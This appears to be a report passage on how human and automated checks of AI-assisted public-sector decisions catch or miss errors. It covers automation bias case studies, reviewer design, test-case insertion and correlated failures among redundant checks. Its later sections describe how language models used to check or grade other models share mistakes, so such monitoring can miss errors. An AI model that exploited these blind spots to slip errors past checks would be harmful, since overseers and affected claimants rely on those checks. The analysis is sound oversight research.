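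Some of the professionals may have noticed the bias and decided that it was not their job to fix it. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, so they had a financial reason to tolerate the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. For a public body, knowingly tolerating bias is a different problem from inattention, but applicants are treated no better.

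Allegheny's workers did better on a similar test, perhaps without intending to. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring reports, it would have screened in 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. The workers actually screened in 62% and 53%. That nine-point gap was the same size as before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the tool from widening the disparity but did not reduce it.

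### Near-total acceptance in Poland and Spain

In some services, staff have hardly ever disagreed with the software. In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system that divided unemployed people into three groups and decided what help they could apply for. The system did not learn from data. According to GISWatch, it gave each piece of information about a person a score from 0 to 8. About a third of people were in the bottom group, which job centres had little to offer.

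Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks had no time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with a supervisor if someone later questioned their decision. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's group, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the system was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The country's audit office found that it could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the bottom group. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled against it.

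The 1% figure may understate how much clerks influenced the results. They also entered each person's answers, which they had to fit into a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who knew the system could probably steer someone into a better group without overriding it. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied a lot between offices, and that some adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person.

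Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and a formula with fixed weights, rather than machine learning, turns the answers into a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the computer's result 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) relies on research from the same year, and adds that officers may question the score less when they are busier. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports a similar figure from officials.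 These sources may all be repeating one old estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate studies would be.

An acceptance rate of 95% sounds damning, but it does not show that the officers were careless. If a system makes an error rate $e$, and its reviewer has a catch rate $c$ and a false override rate $f$, the share of decisions that the reviewer changes is

$$r = ec + (1-e)f$$

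In the invented agency, the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions. The reviewer therefore overrides just under 4% of all decisions, and so accepts about 96% of them while still catching most of the AI's errors.

The formula does set a ceiling, however. Even if every change is a correct one, the catch rate cannot be higher than $r/e$.

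| Share of results that are wrong | Highest possible catch rate if staff change 1% (as in Poland) | Highest possible catch rate if staff change 5% (as in Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |

Polish clerks could have been an effective check only if the scoring was almost always right, which is hard to believe because most job centres wanted the system changed. The Spanish case is less certain. About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, have reported further harm. Their ratings were not necessarily mistakes, because a low rating does not rule out further harm. But if even half of those ratings were wrong, the officers, who changed one score in twenty, could not have corrected them all as well as the errors elsewhere on the scale.

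The investigation also reports that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk. This shows how much can depend on an officer's willingness to raise a score, though it doesn't give the system's error rate, because killings are a tiny fraction of all cases.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Researchers found the opposite behaviour in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county was testing a score from 1 to 20, produced by a statistical model with 460 inputs, and randomly decided which teams would see it. It also agreed to film the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the discussions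 of 207 reports, some with scores and some without.

The teams discussed the case and reached a view before looking up the score. If the score agreed with their view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score in these cases. If it fell in the middle of the range, they disregarded it; one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". If it clearly disagreed with their view, they usually looked for reasons why the tool must be wrong, such as that it gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked information about what had just happened. Only two decisions changed because of a score, and in both the team had planned to screen the report out until it saw a high number.

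Disregarding the scores protects teams from being misled by a faulty tool, but it also prevents them from learning anything from correct scores. The researchers had no record of which scores were wrong, so they could not calculate how often the teams caught errors. Some of the caseworkers' reasons for disagreeing with the scores were also unsound. They often assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records.

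Eiermann and colleagues found no link between the score and the final decision, but their sample was small. Based on their estimate, a ten-point rise in the score could still increase the odds of an investigation by up to about 80%. The caseworkers also knew researchers were watching, the study covers one county, and the tool has changed since.

Staff seem to respond to scores at the top of the range. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, the children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, while little changed for the rest. This fits the two changed decisions in Douglas County and the hint that Allegheny's workers deferred to the mandatory label. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a fault that produces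 false alarms at the top of the scale is more dangerous than one that reorders scores in the middle.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because of who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine tested either online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks like those they do in their jobs, and the few other studies of this type found a much weaker effect. The review is small and its tally is rough (its subgroups add up to ten studies, not nine), but the pattern is plausible and fits the evidence on call workers in Allegheny.

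Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because Polish clerks and Spanish police officers were also doing their own jobs. The Allegheny and Douglas County workers also had separate information about the case. They knew what the caller had said, which was not part of the model's input, and they could read the records themselves. Without information to compare the output with, a reviewer can only decide whether to trust it. The Polish clerk mostly had the same answers that had gone into the computer, and an examiner in Michigan who saw only the averaged weekly wage was in a similar position.

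Reviewers also need time to read a file. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and up to 40 minutes on a difficult one. Polish job centres did not give their clerks that much time. They also made disagreement risky, since a clerk who accepted the computer's result had less to explain if it turned out to be wrong. Allegheny made it harder to disagree by requiring a supervisor's approval to override the mandatory label, and Fogliato and colleagues found signs of automation bias in the cases with that label.

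Finally, some faults show up only when someone compares many cases, so even a careful reviewer who checks one case at a time may never find them. An experienced worker can see that something is wrong when a family with a long record of neglect gets a score of 3, but if the tool scores every family two points too low, no individual file looks strange. The same goes for discrimination, since any one rejected woman may really have been the weaker applicant. HMRC had this problem with flights from Northern Ireland, because each traveller's file looked like a genuine emigrant's.

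It is also uncertain whether a service's reviewers will remain as good when new staff join. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge a report without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the launch would do as well. If not, a service that tests its reviewers in the first year is measuring a skill that later recruits may never acquire.

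## How can a human check be designed so that it works?

Allegheny's call workers had their own information about each case and knew how to use it. Other services can create similar conditions for their reviewers and test whether they catch errors. But the evidence for particular design choices is uneven, and some popular ones, such as written explanations, can make reviewers perform worse.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

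People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to start from it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect advice from a supposed AI affected how people judged defendants. One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of showing AI suggestions to 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the suggestions next to the image. The other eight made their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the suggestions. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the suggestions from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who made their own diagnosis first agreed 65% of the time. Nearly all of this gap came from findings that were not critical to the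 animal's health.

Deciding first made people less likely to follow the AI, but it's less clear that it prevented mistakes. A separate analysis covered findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, where the right answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong about these, the people who decided first were correct 66% of the time, against 62% for the others. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. When the AI was right, those who decided first did slightly worse (94% against 96%).

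The drawback is that people rarely change an answer once they have committed to it. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 findings, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. The teams in Douglas County, who discussed each report before looking up the score, were similarly reluctant to change their minds. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same safeguard for accountants, who would also record their evidence and how confident they are. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or just reinforce a wrong first impression.

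Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer probably suits early deployment best, because nobody yet knows how far to trust the AI. If the agency records these first answers, it can later check whether reviewers who were right kept their answer or switched to the AI's wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the reviewer and the AI agree from the start reveal nothing about reliance. Without a recorded first answer, the agency cannot tell those cases from ones where the reviewer changed their answer to match the AI's.

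Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this kind of record to study 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They generally did better with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Records to check against

A reviewer also needs something to compare the AI's answer with. Allegheny's call workers, for example, had the county's own records. An agency can provide this by putting the original documents one click away from the score.

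However, reviewers need more than the ability to look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people use online research to check long answers from an AI that they knew was usually right. Looking things up made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the AI didn't. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, at least for general knowledge. It should last longer for facts about one claimant, such as what they said on the phone that morning, because the AI may never have been given those facts.

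The records a reviewer uses must also be independent of the AI's data. A Michigan examiner who looked up a claimant's weekly wage and found the same averaged figure had not verified it. Checking a payslip or calling the employer would have verified the wage, but this takes longer and requires more staff to handle private information.

### Making people pause

Some interfaces make the reviewer take an extra step before they can accept the AI's answer. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers, which the AI got right 75% of the time. Half of the participants had to read the AI's arguments for both answers before they could discuss the question with it. This improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, a smaller loss in accuracy on the questions it got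 right would be enough to cancel out the gain. A benefits agency might still choose such an interface if missing an AI error does more harm than changing a correct answer.

Some evidence also supports guided reflection, in which the software leads people through their reasoning. According to a summary in *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. They combined it with explanations of the AI's output, so the reflection may not account for all of the improvement.

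Making reviewers pause without giving them anything to do is unlikely to help much. If the accept button at the invented agency stayed disabled for ten seconds, its reviewers would spend nearly 28 hours a month waiting, and many would probably look at something else in the meantime.

### Explanations can help or mislead

An explanation meant to help a reviewer catch an AI's mistakes can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers gave AI suggestions about tutoring decisions to tutors and to people recruited online. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants about 76%. Adding the AI's written reasoning significantly increased these mistakes, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. One possible reason is that people given a fluent argument were less likely to go back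 to the evidence than people shown highlights.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the EDPS guidance that warned against simply adding a person, describes similarly mixed findings. In one study it cites, explanations worked best when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people were rewarded for getting it right. In another, explanations increased over-reliance.

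A parole experiment seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was. The researchers simulated both the AI and the charts, and balanced the recommendations so that the AI was right only half the time.

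| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Share of "deny" decisions that were correct | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected by chance from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

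The first four rows come from the experiment, and the last is a calculation that casts doubt on its main result. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap but not its direction, so chance differences over a few cases count as bias. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will often do better on one group by chance, and this gap shrinks as the number of cases rises. The racial gap in the experiment shrank by about as much as it would have if the charts had no effect. The gap between men and women followed the same pattern. Daish and colleagues had judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but these figures suggest that they did.

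The improvement in "deny" decisions may have a similar cause. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so a person who is right 60% of the time overall should be right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is hard to explain unless some people denied nobody and were scored as zero, which is much more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. The experiment is weak evidence for bias charts, so an agency that wants to use them should test them on its own staff first.

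### Time for each case

A good interface is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. But Faas and colleagues did not design the workshops to measure which approach caught the most errors, and focusing on known weaknesses is of limited use in early deployment, when many weaknesses are still unknown.

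Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by setting a time limit for half of the images. The experts did not abandon correct answers any more often when rushed, but they relied more on the AI and their mistakes were larger. An agency that counts mistakes without measuring their size could miss the harm done by a heavier caseload.

At the Douglas County teams' pace of 12 minutes a case, checking all 10,000 claims at the invented agency would take 2,000 hours a month. An agency without that much staff time has to choose between checking some cases properly and glancing at all of them. A 15-second check is unlikely to uncover a fault that can only be found by opening the file, even though glancing at every case may look safer.

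### Permission to disagree

Reviewers can correct the AI only if disagreeing with it doesn't get them into trouble. The EDPS warns that even implied consequences can stop them from speaking up, and gives Robodebt as an example of staff under pressure to issue debt notices quickly instead of accurately. A manager can also discourage disagreement without threatening anyone, such as by counting closed cases and ignoring the extra time it takes to reject the AI's output.

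Staff who are given more freedom to overrule the AI can also overrule it when it is right. The agency therefore needs to check whether overrides were correct, while protecting staff who made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

### When only rejections need a reason

Many systems ask staff to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The explanations could help developers find faults, but requiring them only for rejections makes accepting the easier option. A busy reviewer with a vague doubt can accept in one click, or investigate the doubt, write it up and fall behind. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people corrected fewer errors when rejecting a suggestion took more work, which suggests that even a little extra effort matters.

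The UK Home Office reportedly has this arrangement in a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. The tool applies fixed rules to migrants' records to recommend which case staff should act on next, and does not learn from data. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the documents, officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The shorter time limit for acceptances makes the problem worse, because an official who accepts a recommendation too hastily has less time to correct the mistake.

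The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) gives the Home Office's side. In it, the UK's information regulator ruled on whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. The Home Office said that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation also had no effect until someone entered the action in a separate casework system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was ruling on secrecy and did not need to observe how staff used the tool.

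Privacy International has a good case that the design favours acceptance, but the documents don't show that officials were accepting recommendations without scrutiny. The separate casework step is a partial safeguard because it gives staff a second chance to think, although someone who has already accepted the recommendation may treat that step as data entry. The Home Office also said that it checks a random sample from its data and rules every year. This check could find a bad rule, but it would not show whether staff notice one.

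An agency could fix the imbalance by asking reviewers to explain acceptances as well as overrides, preferably by naming the record that supports the decision. But staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for reasons on only a random sample of acceptances would take less work. The invented agency's reviewers accept about 9,600 decisions a month and override about 400. Sampling 5% of acceptances would add about 480 explanations to the 400 or so they already write for overrides, and reviewers could not predict which acceptances they would have to explain.

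### Why people miss rare errors

Even a well-supported reviewer will struggle to catch an AI's mistakes if it is nearly always right. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. One reason is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

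The need for stronger evidence can even be rational. Suppose that a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and treats a missed error and a needless correction as equally bad. The reviewer should then step in only when the AI's decision is more likely to be wrong than right. If $e$ is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong and $d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong from right, the catch rate is

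$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2.6 would catch 90% of errors if half of the AI's decisions were wrong, 57% if 5% were wrong, and only 32% if 1% were wrong. The reviewer's judgement is equally good in all three cases.

Improving the AI therefore helps the public less than the drop in its error rate suggests. If that rate fell from 5% to 1%, a drop of four-fifths, the errors reaching the public would fall by only about two-thirds, because the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

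An agency can counteract this by telling reviewers which mistake is worse. If a missed error counts as ten times as bad as a needless correction, the same reviewer should catch about 85% of errors when 5% of decisions are wrong, but would also wrongly change about 6% of correct decisions, up from less than 1%.

Airports deal with the problem by making threats seem less rare. Their software, known as threat image projection, adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether they caught it. According to the EDPS, this keeps screeners alert and helps them learn from what they miss. The airport can also measure how often its screeners miss a threat, which is hard to do with real threats because they are so rare. However, screeners may learn to spot the fake images instead of real threats.

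### Inserting known errors

A benefits agency can use old cases to test its reviewers. It would take closed cases where the right answer is well established, remove the personal details, attach a wrong AI decision and put them in the normal queue. Reviewers should know that there are test cases but not which ones. Each test case needs full records, since otherwise the reviewer can only guess. The software must also stop the case before it triggers a letter or a payment, and tell the reviewer the right answer soon after the review.

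The measured catch rate depends heavily on which errors are used to test reviewers. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught mixed-up digits far more often than errors that required knowing the rules, so an agency could get a high catch rate by planting many typing mistakes. Cases that claimants won on appeal are more realistic, but they over-represent the errors that claimants noticed. Neither source includes faults that nobody has found yet, and reviewers probably catch those less often than the measured rate suggests.

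All this is more work than counting how often staff override the AI, which most case management systems could do automatically. But a low override rate can mean that the AI is good or that the staff are not paying attention. In this invented example, two services each handle 10,000 cases:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI decisions | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions that staff correct | 180 | 100 |
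| Correct decisions that staff wrongly change | 20 | 100 |
| Total overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that reach the public | 20 | 900 |

Both services have an override rate of 2%, but Service B lets through 45 times as many errors. A falling rate in the months after a launch is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the developers have fixed some faults or that the reviewers have got bored. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because staff could meet it by changing correct decisions. Inserting known errors would distinguish the two services, because staff at Service A would catch about 90 out of 100 and those at Service B about 10.

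### An example with 100 inserted errors

Suppose that the invented agency adds 100 known errors to a month's 10,000 real claims, and its reviewers catch 60 of them. They also override 395 of the AI's decisions on real claims. Senior staff recheck those 395 and find that 300 of the overrides were right and 95 were wrong. If the reviewers caught 60% of the real errors too, the number of real errors was

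$$\frac{300}{0.60} = 500$$

so about 200 wrong decisions reached claimants. The agency could not have worked this out from the overrides alone.

This estimate is rough. With 100 test cases, the true catch rate could reasonably be from 50% to 69%, so between about 130 and 300 errors got through. The estimate also assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 31% of the real errors, as with the hardest type in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the same 300 corrections would mean that there were about 970 errors and 670 got through.

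These numbers are also too small for judging individuals. If ten reviewers each see ten test cases, the true catch rate of someone who catches six could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Punishing low scorers would be unfair and would encourage everyone to reject anything that looked like a test. It makes more sense to pool the results and compare groups, such as staff who learned the job before the AI arrived and staff who joined later. That comparison would take several months of test cases but would show whether newer reviewers are worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

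## How does redundancy reduce errors, and when does it fail?

Each month, about 200 of the invented agency's 500 wrong decisions get past its reviewers. The agency could add a second check to catch them. The benefit depends on how good the second check is and whether it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checks each miss a share $q$ of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to miss an error because the first did, a share $q^2$ gets past both. The agency's reviewers miss 40% of errors, which lets 200 through. Two independent checks of that quality would let through 16%, or 80 errors.

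In practice, an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for another. The correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same errors. To bring it into the formula, let $X_1$ be 1 when the first check misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second check. Both checks miss an error only when $X_1X_2 = 1$, so the share that both miss is the average of that product. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which gives

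$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the result is $0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28$, so 140 of the 500 errors survive.

| Correlation between the misses | Errors that survive both checks | Share of the first check's 200 misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 110 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 170 | 15% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

The last column equals $(1-q)(1-\rho)$. A second check that catches 60% of errors when an agency tests it alone may therefore catch only 30% of the errors that the first check misses.

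Correlation between checks increases missed errors by a larger factor when the checks are good. If each check misses 5% of errors, two independent checks let through 0.25%, but two checks with $\rho = 0.5$ let through 2.6%, about ten times as many. For the agency's weaker reviewers, the same correlation less than doubles the number of errors that get through.

All this assumes that either check can correct a decision by itself. Under that rule the false overrides add up, so two checks that each wrongly change 1% of correct decisions would together wrongly change nearly 190 of the agency's 9,500 correct decisions a month, compared with 95 for one check. The agency could instead require both checks to agree before changing anything. That would almost eliminate false overrides if the checks were independent, but it would let through 320 errors, more than one check would. Services in which two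 doctors read each scan face the same choice.

### Why more checks may not help

Common-cause failures limit what any number of checks can achieve. Suppose that 100 of the agency's 500 errors come from a wrong record that every check relies on, so no check can spot them. Each check independently misses a quarter of the other 400, so it misses 200 errors in total, or 40%. Two checks let through 125 errors, three let through about 106, and ten let through about 100. If each check had missed 40% of all errors independently, three checks would have let through 32 and ten would have let through almost none.

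When a Michigan examiner saw only an averaged weekly wage, adding a third or fourth examiner with the same figure would have cost a lot and caught few additional errors. One phone call to the employer could have shown that the figure was wrong.

It is hard to tell from pairs of checks how many errors all the checks will miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the correlations between pairs of AI models cannot determine how often all the models fail together. On a set of mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the questions, about 2.5 times the rate calculated from the correlations. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, there was none that every model got wrong. An agency therefore can't rely on a rate from someone else's test and has to look in its own cases for errors that all its checks miss.

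### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method is expensive, and it appealed to engineers mainly because they assumed that separate teams would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 trial cases, they ran it on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than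 chance would explain. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if the failures had been independent.

The students had not copied each other, but later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in handling some difficult geometry. People with similar training who work from the same document tend to make mistakes in the same places, and this is probably also true of two benefits officers using the same guidance manual.

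In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They requested 69 programs from 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 trial cases. In the million-case run, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs made the same mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line.

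Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. They call this strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program.

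About a third of the groups failed at least once. Those groups failed on roughly 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419. An average so close to the maximum suggests that nearly all of them contained two programs with the same mistake, and that the vote confirmed their wrong answer. Majority voting protects well against a fault in a single program, but very little against one that many programs share.

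*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. No combination did better than the best single model.

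The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input the rules allow. If benefit decisions follow the same pattern, a second check will help least with unusual households, whose cases most need it.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

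*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Most of the models in this research are now well behind the best available, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. On this evidence, though, it would be unwise to assume that newer models make different mistakes from one another.

The results are no better in law, which is closer to the work of a benefits agency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a vote cannot identify which model was right.

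Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers and found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. Under the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would never be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

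The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. A question such as whether a claimant was in the country in March has a more definite answer. Human annotators were also far from independent by the same measure, but they scored between 4.0 and 5.8.

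In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The formula for two checks uses the correlation between the checks' misses, so Kohli's 0.39 fits it, but the forecasting figure doesn't because it describes how far off the forecasts were. With a correlation of 0.39, about 127 of the invented agency's 500 errors would get past both checks, instead of 80.

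### Using one AI to check another

An agency short of staff might have a second AI review the first one's decisions and send a case to a person only when the two disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this arrangement, in which two models separately judge whether the same statement is true. They tested 15 models, mostly by training simple classifiers to extract a verdict from each model's internal activity. The two models disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. If the agency got the same result, about 60% of its more accurate AI's errors would never reach a person.

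A common recommendation is to choose the second model from a different developer. That lowered the correlation between errors, in one set of comparisons from 0.36 to 0.26, but it barely changed how often both models accepted the same false statement. The general formula, for checks that miss different shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, helps to explain why:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q_1q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

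Suppose the agency's two checks each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, so 123 errors get past both. Switching developers to reduce the correlation to 0.26 would lower that number to 111. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but finding a second check that misses only 30% of errors would lower it from 123 to 100. Using a different developer is worthwhile if it has no drawbacks, but an agency shouldn't accept a noticeably weaker checker to get one.

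A second AI can still be useful even when it is the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can find errors in its own earlier work because, as a checker, it can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task, consult a new source, and follow a checklist written by people. All of these change what the model looks at. For a benefits decision, asking the same model to compare the claimed wage with the payslip is probably more useful than asking a different model to reread the same summary.

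Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that does not require knowing the right answers. The agency asks both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "this person was living in the UK in March" and "this person was not living in the UK in March". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. In their experiments, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers on three sets of questions, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The test cannot expose a shared error when both models consistently accept the same false statement and reject its opposite, as models trained on the same bad records would.

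Two AIs can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would make the same mistake. An agency that uses one AI to measure another's error rate could therefore underestimate it.

An agency can get a better measure by inserting known errors and counting how many each check misses and how many both miss. If it inserts 100 errors and each check misses 40, independent checks would both miss about 16. If both miss 28, the correlation is about 0.5, and the second check catches only 12 of the 40 errors the first missed, half of the roughly 24 an independent check would catch. The same test works for two people, or for a person and an AI.

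### When people know that someone else is checking

With people, a second check can also make the first one worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can leave a site less secure. One reason is common-cause failure. Another is what Sagan called social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect someone else to catch what they miss. A third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels protected takes bigger risks.

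Sagan drew on organisational theory and past accidents, so his argument does not provide an estimate of how much less careful a benefits agency's staff would become. But it is possible to calculate how large a decline would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. One reviewer at the invented agency misses 40% of errors. Two independent reviewers would together miss just as many if each missed 63%. With a correlation of 0.5, each would have to miss only 52%, which means catching 48 errors in 100 instead of 60.

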